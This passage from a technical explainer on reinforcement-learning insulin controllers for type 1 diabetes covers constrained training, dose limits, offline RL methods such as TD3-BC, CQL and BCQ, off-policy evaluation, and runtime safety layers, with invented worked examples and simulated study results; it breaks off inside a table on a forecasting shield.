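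In six simulated patients, adding the penalty reduced catastrophic failures (glucose below 5 mg/dL during a ten-day test) from 4.2% to 0.2%, according to *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Closed-Loop Blood Glucose Control*.

Choosing which saved version of the policy to use mattered even more, because performance rose and fell throughout training. Almost half of the simulated test runs failed with the final version, and nearly a fifth failed with the version that had the lowest risk on separate validation days. The failure rate fell to 0.07% only when the researchers first discarded every version that had let glucose drop below 30 mg/dL on those days.

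A penalty for ending an episode applies only at extreme glucose levels, so by itself it causes little high glucose, but it also doesn't directly discourage a low of 45 mg/dL. A rare penalty of 100,000 among ordinary rewards of a few points can also make training less stable. When the researchers adapted trained policies to new simulated patients, they therefore removed the penalty and added 100 to every reward. The reward is then positive whenever glucose is between about 36 and 570 mg/dL, so the policy usually loses future reward by ending the episode.

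### Limiting the expected amount of low glucose

With a single reward, the designer has to decide how many minutes of high glucose are as bad as one minute of low glucose. Constrained reinforcement learning lets the designer set a limit on lows instead. The program records a reward R and a separate safety cost C, and looks for a policy that

maximises E[Σ γ^t · R(t)] while keeping E[Σ γ^t · C(t)] ≤ d.

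Here E is the average over the training runs, γ is the discount and d is the cost limit. Researchers call this a constrained Markov decision process. The simplest cost is 1 for a reading below 70 mg/dL and 0 for any other. *A Unified Benchmark for Dynamic Medical Treatment Reinforcement Learning* (2026) applies its limit to the average cost over a run. With the simplest cost, that average is the fraction of readings below range, so d could be the recommended 4%.

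A common way to solve the problem, which *A Unified and Constrained View of Regularization-Based Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026) sets out, adds a Lagrange multiplier λ that acts as a price on the safety cost:

max over policies, min over λ ≥ 0, of J_R − λ · (J_C − d).

J_R and J_C are the expected reward and cost. As *Finite-Time Guarantees for Constrained Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability* (2026) explains, when λ is fixed this is ordinary reinforcement learning with the reward R − λ · C. The program improves the policy, measures its cost on a batch of simulated runs and then updates the multiplier:

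new λ = max[0, λ + α · (measured cost − d)],

where α is the step size.

As an invented example, suppose λ is 1.0, α is 10 and the limit is 4%. A larger dinner bolus would add 0.30 to the total reward by reducing high glucose, but would also cause 0.25 extra low readings on average. Its net value is 0.30 − 1.0 × 0.25 = +0.05, so training makes the larger bolus more likely.

In the first batch, the simulated patients spend 9% of the time below 70 mg/dL. The multiplier rises to

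1.0 + 10 × (0.09 − 0.04) = 1.5.

The bolus is now worth 0.30 − 1.5 × 0.25 = −0.075, so training makes it less likely. In the second batch, the policy gives less insulin and time below range falls to 3%. The multiplier drops slightly, to

1.5 + 10 × (0.03 − 0.04) = 1.4.

The larger bolus is still not worth giving. But if time below range stays under 4%, the multiplier will keep falling, and once it drops below 1.2 the larger bolus will be worth giving again. So if more insulin improves the reward, training will probably produce a policy that keeps time below range close to 4% rather than well below it.

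The limit applies to an average, so it allows very uneven results. If 90 of 100 simulated patients spend 1% of the time below 70 mg/dL and the other ten spend 31%, or more than seven hours a day, the average is exactly 4%. One patient could also spend every 25th day entirely at 45 mg/dL and still average 4%. The simple cost treats that day the same as a day at 69 mg/dL. A cost that rises as glucose falls would penalise severe lows more, but the limit would still apply to the average over the training patients and guarantee nothing for any one person. Kwon and colleagues found that policies trained under such limits often failed to meet them on new simulated patients.

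A policy can also break the limit during training, while the multiplier is still adjusting, according to the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which warns against confusing the method with a hard safety filter. In *Learning When to Act* (2026), a study of simulated machines rather than glucose, a policy with a multiplier controlled a pendulum. Its rate of safety violations was 8% for the best saved version and 43% for the final one. A method that overrode unsafe actions had none, by design.

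Constrained policy optimisation, which the textbook also describes, estimates how each update would change the cost and chooses one that should keep the cost under the limit, without first needing a multiplier to rise. But it controls only the expected cost, and its estimates hold only for small changes to the policy.

A constraint on low glucose alone doesn't stop the policy from giving far too little insulin. *On Ensuring that Intelligent Machines Are Well-Behaved* (2017) shows this with a score that penalises only low glucose. As the researchers raised the carbohydrate ratio, which makes meal boluses smaller, simulated lows disappeared and the score reached its maximum of zero. Beyond that point, the score stayed at zero while high glucose kept increasing. Each curve in the paper took 44,000 simulated days, or about 120 years, so nobody could measure this trade-off as precisely in one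 person.

Constrained training may strike a poor compromise for patients like Screven and colleagues' two simulated children, whose hypoglycaemia couldn't be reduced to 4% without much more high glucose. The constraint's multiplier would keep rising until the policy withheld enough insulin to meet the limit, and only the reward would counteract this.

### Limiting the dose

The designer can also restrict which doses the policy can choose. Zhu and colleagues limited the policy to twice the usual basal rate. For someone whose basal rate is 1 unit an hour, the policy could add only 1 unit an hour, so it would need six hours to deliver the 6 units for a 60 g meal. Glucose would be high for much of that time, so the researchers used a calculator for meal boluses instead.

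A policy that handles meals by itself needs a wider range of doses. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Closed-Loop Blood Glucose Control*, the largest five-minute dose is roughly a normal meal bolus, or 43.2 times what the patient's basal rate would deliver in five minutes. For a basal rate of 1 unit an hour, that is 3.6 units. But the policy could give this dose twelve times in an hour, or 43 units in total, so a limit on single doses doesn't prevent insulin stacking. A limit on total insulin over several hours would address stacking more directly, but it could leave a second large meal without enough insulin.

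How the network's output is converted into a dose also matters. In the same study, the output runs from −1 to 1, and the negative half of the range gives no insulin, which makes it easy for the policy to learn to withhold it. When the researchers removed the negative half, catastrophic failures in one simulated child rose from 0% to 6.6%. When they stopped scaling the range to each patient's basal rate, median risk in four difficult simulated patients rose from 9.92 to 11.23.

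Zhao, Chaw and colleagues (2025), in *A safe-enhanced fully closed-loop artificial pancreas controller based on deep reinforcement learning*, identify another problem with dose limits. PPO usually draws its doses from a bell curve, which has no upper or lower limit, so the program moves any draw outside the allowed range to the nearest limit. This makes the smallest and largest allowed doses more likely than intended. They instead use a beta distribution, which never goes outside the range.

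### Guidance before the dose and correction after it

Zhao and colleagues combine a reward designed for safety with a rule that adjusts the dose after the policy chooses it. They trained a separate policy with PPO for each of simglucose's 30 simulated patients. Each policy's only input is the last hour of glucose readings, without meal announcements.

The reward starts from the Kovatchev risk:

r = (1 − risk / 180)².

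The reward is halved when glucose is above 180 mg/dL or between 50 and 70, and is zero below 50. Because the reward is never negative, the policy gains nothing by ending an episode early, and no huge penalty is needed to discourage this. But the reward is almost the same for a mild low as for a mild high (0.43 at 60 mg/dL and 0.44 at 200), so only readings below 50 get a special penalty.

After the policy chooses a dose, the correction rule multiplies it by

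(G_now / 112.517) × (G_now / G_previous)²,

where the two readings are three minutes apart. The rule also reduces insulin at night, with a factor of 0.8 after 8 p.m. and 0.6 in the hours before 3 a.m., and stops it completely when glucose is below 80 mg/dL.

The correction can also increase a dose at the wrong time, because it ignores insulin on board. In the earlier PID example, glucose is 160 mg/dL and falling by 1 mg/dL a minute, with 3 units still to act, so the person needs only about the basal rate. The previous reading would be 163, and the factor is

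(160 / 112.517) × (160 / 163)² = 1.37.

The rule would increase the policy's dose by 37%. The policy doesn't receive past doses as an input, so it has to infer them from the glucose trend.

Zhao and colleagues tested each policy for ten simulated days, with meals that varied by up to 20% in size and 30 minutes in timing. They compared it with a PID controller that received the carbohydrate amounts.

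| Median in 30 simulated patients | Zhao's controller | PID with carbohydrate amounts |
|---|---|---|
| Time in range | 87.5% | 76.5% |
| Time below 70 mg/dL | 0.75% | 2.87% |
| Time above 180 mg/dL | 11.8% | 20.1% |

Simulated patients spent at most 2.0% of the time below range, and none had glucose below 50 or above 300 mg/dL. In these simulations, there were fewer lows without more high glucose overall, although nine of the 30 patients still spent more than 19% of the time above 180 mg/dL.

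It is unclear which part of the design prevented the lows, because Zhao and colleagues didn't test the controller without the correction rule or without the extra penalties in the reward. Their ablations, which removed parts of the system to see what each contributed, covered only ten technical changes to PPO, in a single simulated adolescent. With none of these changes, training failed, but with all ten, the daily reward passed 400 out of a possible 480 after about 4,000 simulated days. Limits on the size of each network update and a bonus for varied doses helped most, while the beta distribution made little difference.

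The adolescent used in all the exploratory experiments had the best result of the 30 simulated patients, with 99.1% of simulated time in range, so the design may suit that patient better than others. On the day examined in detail, this patient's insulin peaked about half an hour before breakfast, which the paper attributes to the regular meal times. In someone who skipped breakfast, that insulin could cause hypoglycaemia.

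The test was also too short to rule out rare severe lows. With none in 300 simulated days, the true rate could still be about one day in 100, or three or four days a year per person. Much longer tests can miss failures too. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Closed-Loop Blood Glucose Control*, one set of policies had no catastrophic failures in the first 12 simulated years of testing but had 20 over the full test of 9,000 ten-day runs.

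## Can a controller learn from recorded data instead of trial and error?

Offline reinforcement learning trains a policy on recorded data without trying new doses. People who use a pump and a CGM already produce suitable records, including their glucose readings, the insulin delivered and the carbohydrates they entered. A policy trained on records from real people also doesn't learn a simulator's errors.

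*A Reinforcement Learning–Based Method for Management of Type 1 Diabetes* (Oroojeni Mohammad Javad, Agboola and colleagues, 2019) was an early application of Q-learning to clinical data. The method chose a basal dose once a day. Because a pump controller chooses one every few minutes, it has far more chances to depart from the recorded data.

### Why untried doses look too good

Q-learning updates its estimates using the value of the best dose in the next state, which may be a dose that nobody gave. The network has to extrapolate that value from the recorded doses. It will overrate some untried doses and underrate others, and choosing the dose with the highest estimate selects the overrated ones.

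A controller may overestimate the benefit of an insulin dose that is too large. In trial-and-error training, it would eventually give that dose to a simulated patient, glucose would fall too far, and the controller would lower its estimate. In offline training, it learns only from recorded data, so it can't try the dose and correct its estimate.

In an invented example, a person's glucose is 250 mg/dL, the target is 100 mg/dL, and one unit of insulin lowers glucose by 50 mg/dL. The correct bolus is therefore 3 units. In similar situations, the records contain boluses of 1, 2 and 3 units, with an average of 2.

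| Bolus | 1 unit | 2 units | 3 units | 8 units |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In the records | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Estimated value | 50 | 58 | 66 | 106 |
| True value | 50 | 58 | 66 | −300 |

Within the records, each extra unit added 8 points, and the network extended that trend beyond them. Plain Q-learning would therefore give 8 units, enough to lower glucose by 400 mg/dL. The false value of 106 also enters the estimates for earlier steps, so the program overrates any dose that leads to this situation, such as a dinner bolus that is too small.

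One remedy is to penalise the policy for departing from the recorded dose. TD3-BC, an actor-critic method, trains the policy to maximise

λ · Q(s, π(s)) − (π(s) − a)²,

where π(s) is the policy's dose, a is the recorded dose and λ sets the weight of the value estimate. If λ is 0.25 and a is the average recorded dose of 2 units, the scores are

2 units: 0.25 × 58 − 0² = 14.5

3 units: 0.25 × 66 − 1² = 15.5

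8 units: 0.25 × 106 − 6² = −9.5.

The policy now gives 3 units, but this protection depends on λ. At λ = 1.5, the 8-unit bolus scores 123 and the 3-unit bolus scores 98, so the policy chooses the overdose again. TD3-BC also trains two value networks and uses the lower of their estimates, which makes it less likely to overrate a dose.

Conservative Q-learning (CQL) instead changes the value estimates during training, lowering them for doses that aren't in the records and raising them for doses that are. If this cuts the estimate for 8 units from 106 to 40, the 3-unit bolus has the highest estimated value. "Conservative" refers to the value estimates and doesn't mean that the policy gives little insulin.

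Batch-constrained Q-learning (BCQ) trains an extra network to generate doses like those recorded in similar situations, and the policy chooses among candidates close to these. In the example, the candidates would probably never include 8 units. All three methods make it hard to discover a better dose if the records contain nothing like it.

### A test on simulated records

*Offline Reinforcement Learning for Safer Blood Glucose Control* compared the three methods on simglucose's 30 simulated patients. A PID controller, tuned separately for each patient, generated the records. The researchers added random variation to its basal doses and a 10% error to the carbohydrate estimates to give the records a wider range of doses. Each policy learned from 100,000 readings, or 208 days of data, from one simulated patient. It set only the basal insulin, while a standard calculator set the meal boluses.

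The study also trained a soft actor-critic policy by trial and error. A test run lasted ten simulated days and counted as a failure if glucose went below 10 or above 1,000 mg/dL.

| Mean in 30 simulated patients | Time in range | Time below 70 mg/dL | Failed runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| TD3-BC | 65.3% | 0.2% | 0% |
| BCQ | 65.8% | 1.0% | 0% |
| CQL | 56.2% | 0.1% | 0% |
| PID | 61.6% | 0.4% | 0% |
| Soft actor-critic | 34.9% | 4.1% | 13.3% |

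TD3-BC raised simulated time in range by 3.7 percentage points compared with the PID controller, or about 53 minutes a day, without increasing low glucose. The gain was largest in the simulated children, whose time in range rose from 54.2% to 60.1% while time below range fell from 1.7% to 0.3%. The gain in the simulated adolescents was only 1.4 points.

Some of the improvement may come from better information rather than better learning, because the policy received an estimate of the carbohydrate still being absorbed and the PID controller did not. The researchers acknowledge this possibility. The comparison is also harsh on soft actor-critic, because they tested its final version, although choosing the best saved version had greatly reduced failures in earlier work. They reasoned that a controller in real use would keep learning, so nobody could stop its training when it performed best.

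TD3-BC needed about 100 simulated days of records to outperform PID. Time in range was poor when it was trained on only about 21 days. One hundred days is far less data than trial-and-error training usually needs, and is a realistic period for collecting data from a real person.

The quality of the records mattered a great deal. When they came from a PID controller with the 20th-best settings, TD3-BC still improved on that controller, cutting simulated time below range by 4.7 percentage points. But compared with a policy trained on records from the best settings, it had 13.2 points less time in range and 8.1 points more time below range. This put its time below range well over the recommended 4% limit, so offline training can produce an unsafe controller even when it improves on the original.

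Four further tests added problems that are common in real use.

| Problem added to the simulation | TD3-BC compared with PID |
|---|---|
| Carbohydrate overestimated by 40% on average, so boluses were too large | 0.6 points less time below range |
| Meal times varying by up to 60 minutes (standard deviation) | At least 3.7 points more time in range |
| Sensor reading up to 30 mg/dL too low for up to half an hour, once or twice a day | At least 5.9 points more time in range |
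| Sensor readings missing for up to half an hour, once or twice a day | At least 2.8 points more time in range |

With missing readings, TD3-BC's simulated time in range was 7.3 percentage points lower than with complete data. The researchers had filled the gaps with the target glucose value, and the policy couldn't distinguish these filled values from real readings. Marking the gaps would be an easy fix, but the result shows how an ordinary data-cleaning decision can affect insulin doses.

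All of these records were simulated, and the researchers tested each policy on the same simulated patient that had produced its data. *A Unified Benchmark for Dynamic Medical Treatment Reinforcement Learning* does the same. This setup shows whether the algorithms can learn from a fixed set of data, but not whether they can learn from real people's records, which contain exercise, illness and unrecorded snacks. Real records also lack the random dose variation that the researchers added to the simulated ones.

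### Adjusting a policy to its user

Some of the same researchers later used offline learning to let people adjust their controller. *Flexible Blood Glucose Control* (Emerson, James and colleagues, 2025) proposes a system in which users look at their past glucose and draw a line underneath it, higher where they like what the controller was doing and lower where they don't. A network learns a reward from these drawings and applies it to the rest of the records. TD3-BC then adjusts the policy to increase this reward, with a penalty for moving away from a policy already trained for safety. Users can change the strength of the adjustment with a slider.

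The researchers simulated the data, the test environment and the users' preferences. They used three simulated patients (one adult, one adolescent and one child) and generated the drawings with formulas. For three common goals, such as raising time in range or reducing lows, the adjusted policies met the goal and had lower average glucose risk than a PID controller. About two days of labelled data were enough.

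The system's performance also held up when 80% of the labels were the opposite of what the user wanted. That is reassuring if users make mistakes, but it may also mean that the labels had limited influence on the policy.

A policy trained offline can struggle to learn behavior that its records contain few examples of. Emerson and colleagues rewarded insulin given in the two hours before regular meals, so that it would already be working when the food arrived. The policy instead gave more insulin after the meals, although simulated time in range after meals still rose from 33.2% to 44.2%. They suggest that the records were the cause, because the PID controller's doses had varied only half as much before meals as after them, leaving the policy few examples of what earlier insulin would do.

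### Real records, simulated patients

In *End-to-end Offline Reinforcement Learning for Glycemia Control* (2023), researchers at Diabeloop, a French company that makes the DBLG1 closed-loop system, trained policies on data from 100 people who used the system in daily life. The data covered an average of 284 days per person and 6.9 million dosing steps in total. The paper describes itself as the first use of offline reinforcement learning on real patients' data. The 2019 work on daily doses came earlier, but this paper may be the first for a dose every five minutes.

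The policy could give up to 10 units of insulin an hour. A calculator set the doses for announced meals, and a separate rule stopped all insulin when it forecast low blood glucose. Although the data were real, the researchers tested the policies on simulated patients.

| Mean in simulated patients | Time in range | Time below 70 mg/dL | Time below 54 mg/dL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing controller | 69.9% | 3.6% | 1.4% |
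| TD3-BC | 74.4% | 2.7% | 0.9% |
| BCQ | 70.4% | 3.9% | 1.0% |
| CQL | 57.8% | 9.9% | 5.1% |

TD3-BC did best again, and its advantage was larger, at 8.0 percentage points of time in range, when the simulated patients didn't announce their meals. CQL is designed to avoid doses that weren't tried in the recorded data, but that doesn't guarantee it will avoid giving too much insulin. Patients on CQL had almost no lows in the earlier study but spent nearly 10% of the time below range in this one, even with the rule that stopped insulin.

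In this design, the policy never interacted with the test simulator during training, so it couldn't learn to exploit the simulator's errors, as a policy trained on that simulator could. This protection is incomplete, though, because the researchers also used simulated results to compare versions of each algorithm.

They then tried to remove the simulator altogether. They split the records of 25 other people, which averaged 333 days per person, into four consecutive parts. They used the first part, about three months, to adapt the policy to each person, and the other three to build an evaluation method, select the best version of the policy and estimate its final performance. By this estimate, adaptation raised average time in range by 1 point, and the lowest individual result rose from 38% to 50%. The effect on lows is unclear, because the paper reports that all measures improved on average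 but also that time below range increased by 1%.

Nobody received insulin from these policies. The figures are estimates of what would have happened if they had.

### Scoring a policy on someone else's decisions

Off-policy evaluation estimates how well a new policy would perform, using records from another controller. Suppose a person's glucose was 180 mg/dL, the pump gave 1 unit of insulin, and glucose later settled at 110. The new policy would have given 3 units. The record contains only the result of 1 unit, so the result of 3 has to be estimated. Assuming a correction factor of 50, meaning each unit lowers glucose by 50 mg/dL, the extra 2 units would have brought it close to 10.

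The Diabeloop team used fitted Q-evaluation, which trains a network to satisfy

Q(s, a) = c + γ · Q(s′, π(s′)).

Here a is the recorded dose, s′ is the next recorded state and π(s′) is the dose the new policy would give there. If c is 1 when glucose is in range and 0 otherwise, Q is approximately the fraction of time in range divided by (1 − γ). With γ at 0.99, a Q of 70 means about 70% time in range. The same method can estimate time below range if c is 1 only for readings under 70 mg/dL.

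The weak point is the term Q(s′, π(s′)), because the network has to extrapolate if the new policy's dose isn't in the records, as it did for the 8-unit bolus. The estimate is therefore least reliable when the new policy differs most from the old one. Severe lows are also rare in the records of a working controller, so the network has few examples from which to learn their causes. The Diabeloop paper acknowledges that the estimates can be inaccurate, although they may still rank policies correctly.

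Recorded doses can also mislead because people choose them for reasons the records omit. Someone who plans to go running may take a smaller bolus and still have a low. If the run isn't in the data, the smaller bolus appears to have led to the low, and a policy might learn to give more insulin in the same situation.

As a second check, the team compared the policies' doses with the glucose recorded half an hour later. The adapted policies tended to give more insulin than the original policy when that glucose was above 200 mg/dL, and less when it was below. These changes were in the right direction, but they don't show that the amounts were safe. Half an hour is also too short to capture insulin's peak effect.

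Research on hospital patients has the same problem. Frost and Harris (2026), in *Insulin4RL*, assembled about 376,000 intravenous insulin decisions for 12,209 people in intensive care. They warn that off-policy evaluation can miss policies that look good on past data but would cause harm in use. In their own tests, fitted Q-evaluation gave accurate estimates for the clinicians' actual decisions and for a policy that imitated them. Evaluation is needed more for the offline policies, which scored higher, but no real outcomes exist to check their scores.

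Frost and Harris also show that the same algorithm learned different policies depending on whether it treated all time steps as equally long or used their real lengths. This matters because researchers often group hospital data into fixed blocks, for example of four hours, although staff measure glucose and change doses at irregular times.

A simpler way to score a policy is to measure how closely its doses match clinicians' doses. *Optimized glycemic control of type 2 diabetes with reinforcement learning* reports that its policy's recommendations differed from clinicians' daily doses by an average of 1.1 to 1.2 units in recorded data. This comparison can reveal very unusual doses, but it can't show that a policy is better than clinicians.

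### Scoring a policy inside a learned predictor

Researchers can also use the records to train a glucose predictor and let the policy control the predicted glucose. *GUIDE* (Khamesian, Balaji and colleagues, 2026) did this with real data from 25 adults who used automated insulin delivery. Its system recommends a bolus, a snack or no action once an hour, but doesn't control the pump. The evaluation assumes that the person always follows the recommendation.

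For each person, the first 80% of the records trained the predictor, which forecasts the next hour of glucose from the previous six hours. The program started each simulated day from a point in the remaining records and fed the predictor's output back into it 24 times to produce the full day. Even the fixed data for the offline algorithms came from these predicted days, so the policy was both trained and tested on simulations built from real records.

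Under the best policy, a version of CQL with an added imitation term, simulated glucose was in range 85.5% of the time and below range 0.5% of the time. In the same people's real records, the figures were 77.4% and 1.4%, but Khamesian and colleagues caution that the simulated and real figures aren't directly comparable.

Their random policy is a better test of how realistic the predictor is. Each hour it chose at random from options that included snacks and boluses of 2 to 15 units, yet simulated glucose was in range 61.8% of the time. The coefficient of variation of glucose was 20.7%, compared with 29.1% in the people's real records. Random insulin and snacks should make glucose less steady than people's own decisions do. Some of the difference could be because each simulated run lasted only a day, but the predictor probably also responds too weakly to insulin and food.

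Testing a policy inside the predictor that trained it is circular. If the predictor wrongly forecasts that 8 units will bring glucose from 250 to 110 mg/dL, the policy learns to give 8 units, and the test shows glucose falling to 110. Reserving later records for the test doesn't solve this, because those records only change where each simulated day starts. A separately built simulator would at least have different errors.

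Deng, Arao and colleagues (2026), in *Patient-specific deep offline artificial pancreas for blood glucose regulation*, used a physiological model instead of a general-purpose predictor. They fitted it to real glucose, insulin, meal and heart-rate data from six people in OhioT1DM, a public dataset that covers 12 people for eight weeks. BCQ and TD3-BC policies both increased time in range in simulations that used the fitted models and the meals and exercise from the same records.

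Two choices weaken this result. The researchers allowed insulin rates up to twice the largest in the records, which permitted the untried doses that offline methods are meant to avoid, although the policies seldom used the maximum. They also evaluated the version of each policy that had earned the highest reward during training, which favours versions that happen to benefit from the model's errors. Only one of the six people had clinically significant lows, so Deng and colleagues consider their evidence stronger for high glucose than for low.

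In *Personalized Type 1 Diabetes Management* (JMIR Diabetes, 2026), Taku, Gupta and Singhal also started from the real OhioT1DM records. But their Q-learning policy learned by trial and error in a simulated environment, so this wasn't offline reinforcement learning, and it was also tested in simulation. Training lasted only ten episodes, and the researchers recommend at least 300 for future work.

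Taku and colleagues report 64.1% time in range for the policy and 62.1% for a neural network that only forecasts glucose. A forecaster gives no insulin, so its figure can only be the share of its predictions that were in range. The two-point difference therefore doesn't show which system would control glucose better. They also present a simulated glucose of 80 mg/dL, one hour after a dose of insulin, as a sign of good control, but the insulin still to act could soon bring it below 70 mg/dL.

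## What does a runtime safety layer do, and when does it fail?

A runtime safety layer checks each dose the controller chooses before the pump delivers it. The layer can reduce or block the dose, and some layers can also stop basal insulin. Constrained training limits low glucose only on average across the simulated patients, so the policy can still propose a dangerous dose for a particular person. Commercial pumps had simple safety layers well before researchers added them to learned policies.

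To compare the layers, take the person from the earlier PID and MPC example, two and a half hours after lunch. Glucose is 160 mg/dL and falling by 1 mg/dL a minute, and 3 units of insulin above basal have yet to act. On basal insulin alone, glucose would settle at 100. Suppose a learned policy ignores the insulin on board and proposes a correction bolus of

(160 − 100) / 50 = 1.2 units.

The right bolus is zero. With 1.2 units, glucose would eventually settle at about 40 mg/dL.

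### Suspending basal insulin

Low-glucose suspend stops basal insulin when the sensor reading falls below a threshold. The first commercial version, in Medtronic's Paradigm Veo pump, stopped it for up to two hours if the user didn't respond to the alarm, according to *Closed-loop insulin delivery for treatment of type 1 diabetes*.

Predictive suspend stops basal insulin when glucose is forecast to fall below a threshold. *Combining continuous glucose monitoring and insulin pumps* (Vettoretti and Facchinetti, 2019) describes an early version that extended the recent glucose trend in a straight line and stopped the insulin if the line fell below 80 mg/dL within 30 minutes.

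Neither layer blocks the 1.2-unit bolus, because the reading is 160 and the 30-minute forecast is 130. The table shows what happens next if each suspension lasts two hours. It uses the insulin response from the MPC example, in which stopping basal for an hour raises glucose by only 4 mg/dL after one hour and 24 after two.

| Glucose in the invented example (mg/dL) | 1 hour | 2 hours | 3 hours | 4 hours |
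|---|---|---|---|---|
| No bolus | 122 | 108 | 103 | 101 |
| Bolus, no suspension | 117 | 79 | 55 | 41 |
| Bolus, basal stopped at 70 mg/dL | 117 | 79 | 57 | 60 |
| Bolus, basal stopped on the forecast | 117 | 81 | 72 | 88 |

Stopping insulin at 70 mg/dL keeps glucose from falling below about 54, but it still spends about two hours under 70. Vettoretti and Facchinetti explain that suspending insulin after a low has begun can shorten the low but not prevent it, because insulin given earlier is still acting. Predictive suspend starts almost an hour sooner and barely avoids the low. It succeeds here because the policy's overdose is only 1.2 units, less than the 2 units withheld by two hours without basal insulin.

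In a randomised trial of 247 people with type 1 diabetes, even the simpler method, which suspends insulin when glucose falls below 70 mg/dL, reduced night-time lows without changing HbA1c (Bergenstal, Klonoff and colleagues, 2013, *Threshold-Based Insulin-Pump Interruption for Reduction of Hypoglycemia*). Bergenstal told Endocrine Today (2013) that it reduced hypoglycaemia by about 40%. *Utility and precision evidence of technology* includes 11 studies of the two methods in people, ten of them randomised, with 1,130 participants in total. Device manufacturers funded five of the trials and gave in-kind support to three more.

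A longer forecast gives the pump more time to act but also causes more false alarms, which leave glucose high. Vettoretti and Facchinetti describe two versions of a system that Bruce Buckingham's group tested overnight in people at home. With a 70-minute forecast, the system reduced the share of nights with low glucose from 26% to 19%, but mean morning glucose was 158 mg/dL, compared with 125 on control nights. With a 30-minute forecast, the share fell from 30% to 16%, and mean morning glucose was 144 mg/dL, compared with 133 on control nights.

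The group had changed other rules too, so the shorter forecast may not explain the whole improvement. The revised system resumed insulin as soon as glucose began to rise. It also did not suspend insulin after a drop of 40 mg/dL or more between consecutive readings, because a drop that steep suggests pressure on the sensor.

Commercial systems combine similar rules. According to *The Advanced Diabetes Technologies for Reduction of the Frequency of Hypoglycemia*, Medtronic's MiniMed 640G stops basal insulin when glucose is within 70 mg/dL of a user-set limit and the 30-minute forecast is within 20 mg/dL of it. With a limit of 70 mg/dL, glucose has to be below 140 and the forecast has to be 90 or less. *The Evolution of Insulin Administration in Type 1 Diabetes* reports that Tandem's Basal-IQ can restart insulin once the sensor reading begins to rise.

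A pump can also reduce basal insulin gradually. The University of Virginia's Brakes algorithm, which its developers tested in simulation, multiplies the basal rate by

φ = 1 / (1 + Γ · R),

where R is Kovatchev's risk and Γ is a personal setting. It acts only when average glucose over 15 minutes is below 120 mg/dL and falling. With Γ at 1, the pump would deliver 37% of the basal rate at 90 mg/dL and 11% at 70.

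### Limits on insulin on board and on single doses

An insulin-on-board limit is the standard protection against stacking. Here it subtracts the 3 units still active from the proposed 1.2 units and blocks the bolus, long before any glucose reading is low.

But if the layer assumes too short a duration for insulin, it might count only half a unit on board and let 0.7 units through. If the food still in the gut were going to raise glucose by 200 mg/dL instead of 90, the person would need a bolus of 2.2 units, but the layer would still give none.

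*In-silico evaluation of an artificial pancreas achieving automatic glycemic control* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2023) added such a limit to a predictive controller that received no meal announcements. In nine simulated adults, mean time at or below 70 mg/dL fell from 19.7% to 13.3%, while time above 180 mg/dL rose from 3.3% to 4.9%. The reduction in low-glucose risk wasn't statistically significant.

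Assuming a three-hour insulin duration for everyone suited some simulated adults much better than others. In one adult, time above 180 mg/dL rose from 8.3% to 18.3%. In another, time at or below 70 mg/dL fell only from 28.9% to 26.0%. A second change, which made the controller adjust insulin more cautiously as glucose fell, reduced the group's mean time at or below 70 to 5.8%, but time above 180 increased to 8.2%.

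A maximum dose protects mainly against gross errors, such as a 50-unit dose caused by a software fault. A maximum high enough for meal boluses also allows the 1.2-unit bolus.

### Fixed rules and backup controllers

Researchers can put the same kinds of rules around a learned policy. Kwon and colleagues tested a set that they call a rule-based shield:

- Below 70 mg/dL, it blocks insulin and makes the person eat, for example, 15 g of carbohydrate.
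- Below 100 mg/dL and falling, it blocks boluses.
- Above 250 mg/dL with less than 2 units on board, it forces a correction bolus.

At 160 mg/dL none of these rules applies, so the shield allows the 1.2-unit bolus. It checks insulin on board only before forcing a correction.

A safety layer can also run a trusted controller alongside the learned policy and switch to it when the policy outputs an unsafe dose. In the example, PID with insulin feedback would set 1.0 unit an hour and MPC would set 1.1, so switching to either would cancel the bolus.

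The difficulty is knowing when to switch to the backup. Waiting for low glucose would be too late, because the backup can't remove insulin already delivered. A better test is whether the backup could still prevent a low by stopping basal insulin immediately after the proposed dose. In the example's model, this would work after a 2-unit bolus, with glucose falling to about 88 mg/dL, but after a 3-unit bolus glucose would still fall to about 50. The test would therefore allow the unnecessary 1.2-unit bolus, and the backup would have to correct it afterwards.

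The test also depends on the accuracy of its model. If the person's insulin acts more strongly than the model assumes, the layer may switch to the backup too late to prevent low blood glucose.

A conventional controller can also guide a learned policy without acting as a backup. *Evaluation of blood glucose level control in type 1 diabetic patients* (Viroonluecha, Egea-Lopez and Santa, 2022) describes a design by Lin and colleagues in which a PID controller supplies the initial policy and an adaptive limit regulates its doses. Some hybrid designs use MPC to limit the learned policy's dose.

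### Constrained policies on new simulated patients

Kwon and colleagues ran the most detailed test of safety layers for learned policies. They began by measuring how constrained policies perform on new patients. They used eight algorithms, including constrained policy optimisation (CPO) and PPO with a Lagrange multiplier, and trained a separate policy with each for three age groups and three treatment groups (type 1 diabetes with a pump, and type 2 with and without one). They trained each policy on one simulated patient for five million five-minute steps, or nearly 48 simulated years. They then tested it for seven simulated days on each of the nine other patients in its group.

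The policies recommended boluses and carbohydrate, while basal insulin stayed fixed. They received the size and timing of the next scheduled meal, so the experiment didn't test unannounced meals. Even the "unshielded" policies had some protection, because the simulator rejected boluses when the sensor read below 70 mg/dL and required at least an hour between boluses.

| Simulated result, all diabetes types | Time in range, training patient | Time in range, new patients | Risk index, training patient | Risk index, new patients |
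|---|---|---|---|---|
| CPO | 87.3% | 76.7% | 4.1 | 5.7 |
| PPO with a multiplier | 85.3% | 75.2% | 4.1 | 6.2 |
| FOCOPS (largest drop) | 88.1% | 75.4% | 3.5 | 6.3 |
| PCPO (failed in training) | 36.7% | 38.8% | 20.3 | 20.0 |

Every algorithm except PCPO met the paper's safety targets on the simulated training patients, with over 80% of time in range and a risk index below 5. On new simulated patients, all seven missed both targets and time in range fell by 8 to 13 percentage points, so the constraint had limited risk only for the patients used in training.

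Training on a single patient made a large gap likely. Training on many varied patients might reduce it, but the experiment doesn't show how well training with constraints could work in that case.

### A shield that forecasts each dose

The main safety layer in the study forecasts glucose for several possible doses. Its forecaster learns a set of glucose curves from simulated data and combines them to fit the patient's recent history. If each column of G is one curve's prediction and y is what happened to glucose, it chooses the weights w that minimise

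‖G·w − y‖² + λ‖w‖².

The second term discourages extreme weights. The forecaster can therefore adapt to a new patient without retraining.

What the shield does depends on current glucose:

| Current glucose | Action |
|---|---|
| Below 60 mg/dL | Calls for carbohydrate and blocks or strongly discourages insulin |
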